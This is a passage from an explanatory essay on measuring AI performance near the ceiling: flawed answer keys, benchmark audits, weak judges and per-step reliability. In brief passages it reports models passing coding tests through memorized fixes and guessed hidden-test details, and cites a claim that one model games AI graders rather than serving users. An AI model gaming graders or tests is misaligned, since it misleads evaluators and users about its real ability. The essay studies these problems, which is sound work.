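In practice nobody knows the true chances, but pairs of cases with identical information can give a range for the ideal predictor's accuracy. Suppose two such patients have different outcomes 18 percent of the time. If e is the ideal predictor's error rate for a pair, and the outcomes are independent, they differ with probability 2e(1−e). If e is the same for every pair, 2e(1−e) = 0.18, so e is 10 percent. If some patients are easier to predict than others, the average error rate can be higher, but not above 18 percent. The ideal accuracy is therefore between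 82 and 90 percent, apart from sampling error and mistakes in the recorded outcomes.

This limit applies only to the information in the records. A new blood test might distinguish patients who previously looked identical and so lower the irreducible error. If scores level off at 85 percent, models may have extracted everything the records contain, but doctors could still improve predictions by measuring something else.

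In poker, too, the best possible result depends partly on chance. Bowling and colleagues calculated that when both players play perfectly, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. The other player loses that amount on average and cannot do better against a perfect dealer. To reduce the effect of luck when comparing programs, the researchers replayed each deal with the players' positions swapped.

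### What can improve after the optimum

Players with the same perfect score can still differ in how much computation they use for each move. In the endgames with a king and queen, or a king and rook, against a lone king, Leela's early network played perfectly with 400 simulations per move, while the late network did so without any search. In Hex, Jones found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. Whether the extra training reduces total compute depends on how many games the agent will play.

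A stricter standard can also reveal differences among moves that all win. Husna and Müller checked whether KataGo preserved the best overall result and whether it chose the move that improved the position most in the local battles. On 345 Go positions, its strong network with a small search always preserved the result but chose the most valuable move only 73.8 percent of the time.

Against an opponent who makes mistakes, some optimal moves are better than others. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) calls a game ultra-strongly solved if a known strategy increases the chance of beating the game-theoretic value against a fallible opponent. In many theoretically drawn positions in Nine Men's Morris, one player is a single small mistake away from losing. Suppose a player has two drawing moves. The first leaves the opponent ten replies, only one of which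 avoids defeat, and the second leaves ten replies, nine of which do. Both moves draw against a perfect opponent, but against someone who replies at random, the first wins 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent.

No single strategy for setting traps is best against every opponent, because people and programs find different positions difficult. In a fully solved game like Nine Men's Morris, a player can set traps without risk by choosing only among moves that preserve the draw. In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, trying to exploit an opponent can be risky. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option at random a third of the time guarantees a tie on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every time, but it would lose every time if the opponent switched to scissors.

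Cepheus does not adapt to its opponents, but it still won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the top fifth of the regular human players on its website. This was well above the 50 thousandths that professionals commonly aim to win from weaker opponents. A program that adapted to those players' habits might have won more, at the risk of becoming exploitable.

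## What audits of answer keys found

The answer key for a solved chess endgame is proven correct, but most tests of AI systems use keys that people wrote, and some of those answers are wrong. If 3 percent of a key is wrong, a solver who answers every question correctly scores about 97 percent, and greater ability cannot raise its logit above about 3.5.

| Wrong answers in the key | Flawless solver's score | Logit |
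|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.60 |
| 3% | 97% | 3.48 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

A faulty key also shrinks the measured gaps between solvers below that line. Two systems that answer 99 and 99.9 percent of questions correctly are 2.31 logits apart. If the key is wrong on 3 percent of the items and neither system ever gives the key's wrong answer, they score 96.0 and 96.9 percent, and the measured gap falls to 0.26 logits.

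To score above the line, a solver has to give some of the same wrong answers as the key. On a test of 1,000 items with 30 wrong answers in the key, a score of 985 requires at least 15 such matches. When the answers are long numbers, chance is a poor explanation, because two people who make independent mistakes in a calculation rarely end up with the same result. The solver may have memorized the key, or it may have fallen for the same trap as the person who wrote it. (On a yes-or-no question, a mistaken solver always agrees with a mistaken key.)

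An innocent explanation is also possible, because many faulty items are ambiguous and a good solver may read them the way the author did. If the faulty 3 percent each had two equally reasonable readings, a flawless solver who picked one at random would average 98.5 percent.

The line is uncertain if auditors have checked only a sample. Three errors in 100 randomly chosen items are compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 8 percent.

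### The first audits

Image recognition had this problem before language models did. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave each picture a single label, although many pictures show several objects. A system could lose a point for naming the dog when the label was "ball". In 2020, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues released new labels for ImageNet's validation images that allow more than one correct answer per picture.

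A year later, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. They used an algorithm to pick out items for which a trained model predicted a different label with high confidence, and human raters then checked those items. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 percent. Northcutt's team also found that such errors can lead people to choose the weaker of two models, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

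MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, was one of the early language model tests to be audited. In 2024, 14 experts rechecked a subset called MMLU-Redux by hand and estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors. Vendrow's team later reviewed 100 of the same questions, all on high school math, and agreed with the experts on 99. On the other, an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

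### Cleaning up old tests

Vendrow and colleagues wanted "platinum benchmarks", tests on which 100 percent is attainable. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. In the fourteen text-only benchmarks, they found flaws in 336 of 3,062 questions, or 11 percent. They corrected the answers to 26 and removed the other 310, which were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In one arithmetic problem, a farm has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next.

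The share of flawed questions varied widely between tests. In SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, 90 of 250 questions were flawed, but in the high school math part of MMLU, only 2 of 270 were.

The audit found 27 flawed questions in a sample of 300 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which suggests a maximum score of 91 percent. But the models averaged only 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 on the cleaned version. The average model was therefore marked wrong on only about five of the flawed questions and matched the key on the other 22 or so. Memorization could explain some of these matches, and others probably come from ambiguous questions that have one obvious reading.

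The audit also found real model errors that people had been dismissing as noise in the answer key. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". On the high school math questions, flaws in the test caused only 5 percent of the models' errors. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, but a score that levels off at 95 percent may still reflect both flawed questions and real model errors, and only an audit can tell them apart.

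Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used statistics to decide which questions to check. In the Rasch model, a stronger test-taker has a better chance on every item, so success on one item should correlate positively with success on the others. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong. The team tested this on nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each, and asked reviewers to check the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) were flawed. That figure measures how well the search works, not how common flawed questions are in the whole benchmark, because the reviewers saw only the most suspicious ones.

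On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 flawed questions that Vendrow's audit had missed. Truong and colleagues also defined flaws more broadly, counting mistakes by the grading program. In their copy of GSM8K, about 30 of the first 100 questions had a problem, and in roughly 28 of those the problem was the grading. For example, on a question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

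Repairing GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Ranks near the top of such an easy test are fragile, though. In Vendrow's cleaned sample, DeepSeek-R1 made one mistake and five other models made two, so one more mistake would have lowered its rank by several places.

### Hard exams with hard-to-check answers

These problems also occur when experts write the questions. Difficult questions are hard to check because few people can solve them. Humanity's Last Exam collects questions from specialists in many fields and was intended to be too hard for the AI systems of its time. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse concluded that about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. AI systems scored substantially higher on HLE-Verified, a later revision with corrections by experts. Researchers have started to replace the original questions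 with HLE-Gold, a subset from that project, as in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026).

The physics questions were flawed more often. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol several times on 202 of them. Physicists then reviewed the 98 questions that the model failed on every attempt. The question or its reference solution was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model was wrong in 8. At least 86 of the 202 questions, or about 43 percent, were therefore flawed.

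The team also audited five other physics benchmarks. Across all six, it attributed 194 of 308 apparent failures to faulty questions or solutions, 95 to grading errors, and only 19 to the model. In one grading error, on a problem about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave no credit.

Ansari's team repaired or excluded the flawed questions, replaced the graders, and tested three leading models again. The table shows the models' average accuracy before and after these changes, in percent.

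| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

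The order of the three models changed on PHYBench and UGPhysics, with GPT-5.6-Sol moving into first place on both. The method may have helped GPT-5.6-Sol because, in the first four rows, the auditors checked only questions it had failed and then excluded the flawed ones. The other two models may have lost credit for excluded questions on which their answers had matched the key.

Exclusion alone could also explain the higher score on Humanity's Last Exam. A score of 47.3 percent on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If the model always failed the 86 excluded questions, removing them would raise its score to 95.5 out of 116, or 82 percent, with no change in its answers. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the excluded questions but lost the point because the reference solution was wrong.

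Their audits of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark avoid this problem because the physicists reviewed every question in the audited set, whatever the model had answered, and repaired flawed ones where they could. They could not see CritPt's official solutions, so they derived their own for 56 of its 70 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 percent against their solutions even before they changed any wording, compared with a published score of 32.3 percent on the full set. Ansari's team therefore attributes most of the gap to differences in evaluation rather than flaws in the questions.

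The remaining failures are informative because the questions are now sound. One particle physics problem asked for the sum of three factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead.

Mathematics tests have similar flaws. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version of June 12 changed 135 problems and dropped 12 more, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that the institute was extending its audits to other people's tests through Benchmark Reviews, an initiative meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark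 quality.

### Passing tasks that should be nearly impossible

The audit of SWE-bench Verified found material flaws in about 82 of its 500 programming tasks, as well as evidence of memorization. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each task under review. The most common flaw was tests that required details missing from the task description. One task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name fails.

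OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't mention. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1, and a guess that hidden tests would check for it. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for such knowledge, and all three could reproduce the original fix for at least some tasks.

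Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the whole test. A score can therefore include memorized answers even if it is lower than a flawless solver would get, as the best published score on this test was.

On the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, the best score of 80.3 percent was above the line, partly because lax tests raise scores. Engineers chose lax tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while AI agents with a human supervisor did so in 4.1 percent. The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken overall, and the supervised agents judged 200 to be. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro. It did not re-score the models after either audit, so the effect on their ranking is unknown.

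### When the model corrects the experts

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe in *TheoPhysEval* what happens when a system becomes more accurate than the people who wrote the key. They asked specialists for problems from current theoretical physics whose answers were known, easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The final set contains 50 problems on topics from fluid flow to black holes, and few physicists could attempt more than a fraction of them.

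To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the team specified values for the physical quantities and graded the resulting numbers. It tested five AI agents that could write and run programs and, in the main test, search the web.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
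| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's initial score was below its final 49 out of 50 because the graders thought it had also failed several other problems. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in every case Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Chandra's team doesn't give the number of corrections, but even a few matter a lot this close to a perfect score. If four wrong solutions had stayed in the key, Astra would have scored 45, or 2.20 logits instead of 3.89.

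The one remaining failure is on a different type of question, which shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. This is much easier for someone who started with the equation. The intended solution also plays on the question's wording. None of the five agents solved it. The team kept the question because researchers sometimes face imprecise data of this kind, but failing it is weak evidence of a gap in Astra's physics ability.

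The score is still uncertain, because each agent took the test only once. A result of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate between about 90 and 99.6 percent on similar problems.

Astra and a specialist could also have made the same error without anyone noticing. Independent mistakes are unlikely to agree, since most answers are numbers that are hard to match by chance. But some specialists used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so their mistakes may not be fully independent of a model's. With web search, Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved. Chandra and colleagues don't report how the agents ranked before the corrections.

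These results also make the low published scores on CritPt harder to believe. Chandra's team considered its own problems more advanced on average than CritPt's, yet the agents did much better on them. The team suspected inaccurate grading elsewhere, and Ansari's audit supports that suspicion.

### What an audit can miss

Reviewing only the questions where a model disagrees with the key is efficient, but it biases the result because it can only raise the model's score. For example, a key might be wrong on 60 of 1,000 questions, and a model might match the key on 900. The model is right on 40 of the 60 wrong entries and makes the same mistake as the key on the other 20. Reviewers who check the 100 mismatches will raise the score from 900 to 940, but the true score is 920 because the 20 shared mistakes still count as correct.

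Checking a random sample of the matches as well would correct for this. In the example, 100 randomly chosen matches would include about two shared mistakes, enough to show that they exist. Comparing several models also helps, because a mistake then goes unnoticed only if all of them share it. Even so, Vendrow's team describes its error counts as lower bounds, because every model may read an ambiguous question the same way the key does. The correlation method used by Truong's team can miss similar errors. If every model gives the key's answer, scores on that item don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything.

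Removing disputed questions can also make a test easier, because experts are more likely to disagree about hard problems than easy ones. If a model has a 99 percent chance of answering each of 80 easy questions correctly and a 50 percent chance on each of 20 hard ones, its expected score is 89.2 percent. If auditors drop ten of the hard questions, the expected score rises to 93.6 percent, and fewer questions remain that could separate strong models. Repairing questions avoids most of this loss. Ansari's team repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and excluded only one. But repairs also require judgment, since a clarification may give away part of the solution.

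Some questions have no single right answer. A ThaiExam question may depend on cultural norms, and a medical question may ask for the "second most common" cause of something that varies between countries. Ambiguous physics questions often leave a convention unstated. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without defining its units of spin. Two standard choices give answers that differ by a factor of four. An auditor can add the missing convention, or accept both answers, as Chandra's team did for two of its problems. If neither is possible, a perfect score shows only that the solver made the same choices as the author.

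Auditors also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified came from an audit in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to select 500 good ones, and at least 16 percent of those 500 were still flawed. A key that is still wrong on 1 percent of the items cannot be used to confirm that a system is right 99.9 percent of the time, and checking the key more carefully requires people who can reliably solve the questions themselves.

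## Why human answers cannot certify better-than-human performance

Auditors can correct an answer key only where they know better than its author. Once a system is more accurate than any available expert, graders who use a key made of human answers will mark some of the system's correct answers wrong.

Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions and the human-written answer key is right on 95 percent of them. A model is right on 99 percent, and its mistakes are independent of the key's. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05 percent of the questions, so they agree there. They also agree when both are wrong, on another 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 percent, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The model therefore scores 94.1 percent. A model that copied the key, mistakes included, would score 100 percent while being right on only 95 percent of the questions.

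If h is the key's accuracy and m is the model's, the expected score is hm + (1−h)(1−m).

### The same score for better and worse models

When a model and the human answer key disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. Let h be the key's accuracy, x the share of questions on which only the model is right, and y the share on which only the key is right. The model's accuracy is h + x − y, and its score against the key is 1 − x − y. The model is more accurate than the humans if x is larger than y, but swapping x and y leaves the score unchanged. So we cannot tell from the score which is more accurate unless we assume something about how their mistakes overlap.

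In the example, a model that scores 94.1 percent could have any accuracy from 89.1 to 99.1 percent, but one that scores 100 percent must be exactly as accurate as the key.

The overlap matters a lot in practice because people and models often get the same trick questions wrong. The table shows expected scores for two cases, one where the model's mistakes are independent of the key's and one where the model errs only on questions where the key is also wrong.

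| Model's true accuracy | Score, independent mistakes | Score, all mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 97% | 92.3% | 98% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 96% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

In the last column, the ranking is reversed because a better model loses a point for each mistake it avoids. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this always happens on two-option questions when every model is right wherever the source of the answer key is right. They cite evidence that real classifiers come close to this pattern, since a better classifier is usually right where a worse one is right, and in some other cases too.

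They also tried it with AI-written answer keys for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. They made artificial, strictly better versions of a Claude Sonnet model's answers by correcting some of its mistakes. Grading these versions with a key written by GPT-4, which gets 84 percent of MMLU right, badly scrambled their order. A key written by Llama 3 70B (79 percent) scrambled the order of the top ten real models in a public MMLU ranking from July 2024 in much the same way, though it didn't fully reverse it.

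### Pooling several people's answers

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. If three people are each right 95 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right on 99.3 percent of yes-or-no questions. With five people, it is right on 99.9 percent. The model with 99 percent accuracy would score 98.3 percent against the three-person key and 98.9 percent against the five-person key, and the model that copies a single annotator would no longer get a perfect score. A pooled key can therefore show that a model is better than a typical individual.

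But this also depends on people's mistakes being independent. Suppose 3 percent of the questions contain a trap that catches everybody, and each person's other mistakes are independent. Three voters reach 96.9 percent, and a thousand cannot exceed 97 percent. Pooling is also hardest on the questions where it would help most, the ones that still separate leading models, because few people can answer them at all.

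### How much work a weaker judge can save

One way to correct for a flawed answer key is to use it for most questions and pay experts to label a smaller number reliably. The tester uses the expert labels to estimate the key's average error, then subtracts that error from the score. Many evaluators hope to cut the cost further by using an AI model as the judge. Dorner and colleagues studied how much expert labeling such a judge can save.

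The number of expert labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each expert label can be worth at most 1/(1−ρ²) expert labels used without the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model succeeds at the task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge saves at most half of the expert labels.

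Suppose the key with 95 percent accuracy in the running example now comes from a judge. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge will reject about 59. Only 9.5 of these are real mistakes by the model and the other 49.5 are false alarms, so the verdicts carry little information about where the model fails. Here ρ² is 0.14, and a job that needed 1,000 expert labels would still need about 860. To get near the limit of one half, a judge of this model would have to catch every real mistake and raise only one false alarm for each.

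On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible savings almost always stayed below the limit. The main exception was leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. They also show that a judge's rate of agreement with experts, which people usually cite in its favor, guarantees very little. A judge with 95 percent agreement can overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so it can reliably rank only models more than 10 points apart.

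The same limits apply to human judges who are less accurate than the model, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers. The limits loosen when judging an answer is easier than producing it. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, an expert label can be worth up to 20 ordinary labels instead of 2. This is one reason to build judges that run explicit checks before giving a verdict, the approach that *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys.

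The theorem also assumes that the tester picks questions for the experts at random. In the example, the judge and model disagree on only 5.9 percent of questions. If the tester sent half of the expert labels to those questions, each label would be worth about five labels on randomly chosen questions. The experts would still have to be right about those questions, which are probably among the hardest.

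A later paper, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In principle this can recover the true accuracy exactly. If the judge is known to accept 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, an acceptance rate of 94.1 percent implies an accuracy of (0.941 − 0.05)/0.90, or 99 percent. Near 100 percent, though, the estimate is very sensitive to those error rates. If the judge really accepts 96 percent of correct answers, the same data imply an accuracy of 97.9 percent, which roughly doubles the model's estimated mistakes. If it accepts 94 percent, the formula gives an accuracy slightly above 100 percent.

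### TASTE, a test of research judgment

For some questions, the best available answer key is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, so the paper uses experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and 10 researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field evaluated them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement. But when researchers were still highly confident in a judgment after discussion, colleagues outside that discussion agreed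 with it 68 percent of the time.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one confident researcher had scored the two at least 2 points apart. They estimated human accuracy at 77 percent by comparing that researcher's preference with scores from people who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference on 60 percent of the pairs, and every other model scored within the range of chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

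The ceiling is higher than the human figure of 77 percent. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and the researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. To agree 77 percent of the time, they must each be right about 87 percent of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A flawless judge would then match 87 percent of the labels. A model that matched 85 percent would be right 98 percent of the time, far more often than the researchers. But an ordinary judge that had learned these ten people's preferences could get the same score. If the confident labels are more reliable than the judgments Baig and colleagues compared them with, the ceiling is higher than 87 percent.

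The models' low scores are also ambiguous. Fable 5 matched 69 percent of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score implies that it matched only about 4 of the other 18. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models apparently gave that a lot of weight anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those pairs. Their low scores therefore seem to reflect the wrong criterion more than an inability to tell good research from bad.

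Readers raised other objections in the comments on *TASTE*. Unlike the models, the researchers could discuss their judgments. Both had little time or text to work with, and one reader estimated that the humans had about 10 minutes per proposal. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than two researchers after a discussion. Each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 points either way because the benchmark has only 92 pairs.

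Transcripts of the discussions suggest that only some of the disagreements had a right answer. In 17 percent of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent somebody didn't know about earlier work. In another 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about facts that experiments could in principle settle, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. No experiment would resolve those disagreements, and it isn't clear what better-than-human judgment would mean in such cases.

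### Evidence that does not depend on a human key

A mathematical proof can be checked without anyone knowing the answer in advance. In the programming language Lean, a small, trusted program verifies every step of a proof. In November 2026, people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that somebody had announced a Lean proof made with Claude. Humans had no answer key for that problem, and our confidence that each step is valid isn't limited by any expert's error rate.

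Lean checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. For example, a theorem about "every prime number divisible by four" is easy to prove because there are no such primes. A single proof also shows only that the problem was within reach. Calculating a success rate would require counting the failed attempts too.

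Programs can be checked by running them, though the result is only as good as the test, as OpenAI found when it audited coding benchmarks. A test that runs the whole task is harder to fool than a few checks on the code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test of this kind with Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had been reviewed, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The testers therefore didn't need a list of correct attacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

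Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, and they don't show how human experts would have done on the same network. Showing that requires a human baseline, which records how well people performed, rather than an answer key written by people. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, has such a baseline. The game determines whether a player has completed a level, and human players only supply a number of moves for comparison, so a model can beat the human result without losing points. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of the levels it completed, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. These figures don't show how the model compares with the best human players.

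Direct contests also measure performance without relying on human judgment. If a program beats the world champion at Go, the win counts whatever anyone thinks of its moves. But it doesn't show that the program can beat everybody, since KataGo, a strong Go program, lost games to a weak adversary.

Later outcomes can show whether predictions were right. If a forecaster is right 99 percent of the time and human experts 95 percent, with independent mistakes, about 145 questions with known outcomes are enough to separate them by two standard errors. It is usually harder to find an outcome that comes soon enough and isn't another human opinion. *TastyBench* tested research judgment by asking models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations, but says citations are probably a flawed measure. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scored proposals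 by how well they matched later research. When graduate students compared proposals from a model trained on this score with proposals derived from published papers, the model's won 25 times, lost 25 and tied 10. So the score tracks something that experts value. But the copying problem remains, because a proposal better than anything the field went on to try would match nothing and score badly.

### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

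Two answers can contradict each other even when nobody can say which is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in three areas. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records moved up and down over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. In each case, the checker needed to understand a simple rule but didn't need to be good at chess, forecasting or law.

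These checks put an upper limit on accuracy. If two versions of a yes-or-no question must have the same answer and the model answers them differently, one of its answers is wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 2 percent of such pairs is therefore at most 99 percent accurate on those questions. The checks don't set a lower limit, because a model that makes the same mistake in both versions will pass. An engine that called every position equal, for example, would never contradict itself.

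### Showing experts the model's argument

People can often recognize a correct argument that they could not have found. For example, specialists corrected their own physics solutions after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them. To find out whether the model is more accurate than the answer key, experts only need to check the questions on which the two disagree, because the rest add equally to both accuracies. In the running example, they would check 59 of the 1,000 questions, and the model would be right on about 49.5 of them.

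Experts may accept a persuasive argument that is wrong, but the test can tolerate some of these errors. Suppose a model is only as accurate as the key, at 95 percent, again with independent mistakes. It would disagree with the key on 95 questions and be right on half of them. For it to look as good as the stronger model, which wins 84 percent of its disagreements, the experts would have to accept its arguments on about two thirds of the questions where it was wrong, even if they accepted all of its correct arguments. To estimate how often experts accept wrong arguments, testers can mix in arguments for answers they know to be false.

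The method fails when experts can't follow the argument at all. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models writing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Using an AI judge instead brings back the limits on weaker judges and may add a new problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

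### How much work has a checkable result

People disagree about how widely these methods apply. In the discussion of TASTE, its creator argued that tests of research judgment based on clear metrics are easier to build and scale up than tests based on human preference. On that view, developers will build many of them by default, and models will get much better at research with checkable results. It is uncertain whether that skill will carry over to other research. If it does, results on checkable tasks would be indirect evidence of ability on tasks that nobody can check.

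The same person also said that a large portion of the tasks we want AI to do well are ultimately grounded in human preferences. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on executive decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. But it notes that different evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding new models becomes infeasible once the original experts are unavailable.

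The most direct evidence that a model can do well on one of the two kinds of task and fall short on the other is from Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its index of general capability. Because that standard is itself a human judgment, the test could not have certified a model as better than human in every respect. It could still detect work that wasn't good enough, because this only requires judges to recognize faults, which is much easier than recognizing work better than any they could have done.

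## Repeated trials and the reliability left above 99 percent

Real work, like the tasks Epoch AI gave its six models, usually takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If a system completes each step correctly with probability p and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps correctly is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake |
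|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Each extra nine in the accuracy per step makes the error-free run about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a system can complete with success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. Starting from 99 percent accuracy, that number roughly doubles at 99.5 percent, again at 99.75, and again at 99.875. On a test of single steps, these gains would look as if the system were running out of room to improve.

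The table also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes has an effective rate of 99.9 percent. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the success rate per step stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

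Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its accuracy on turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

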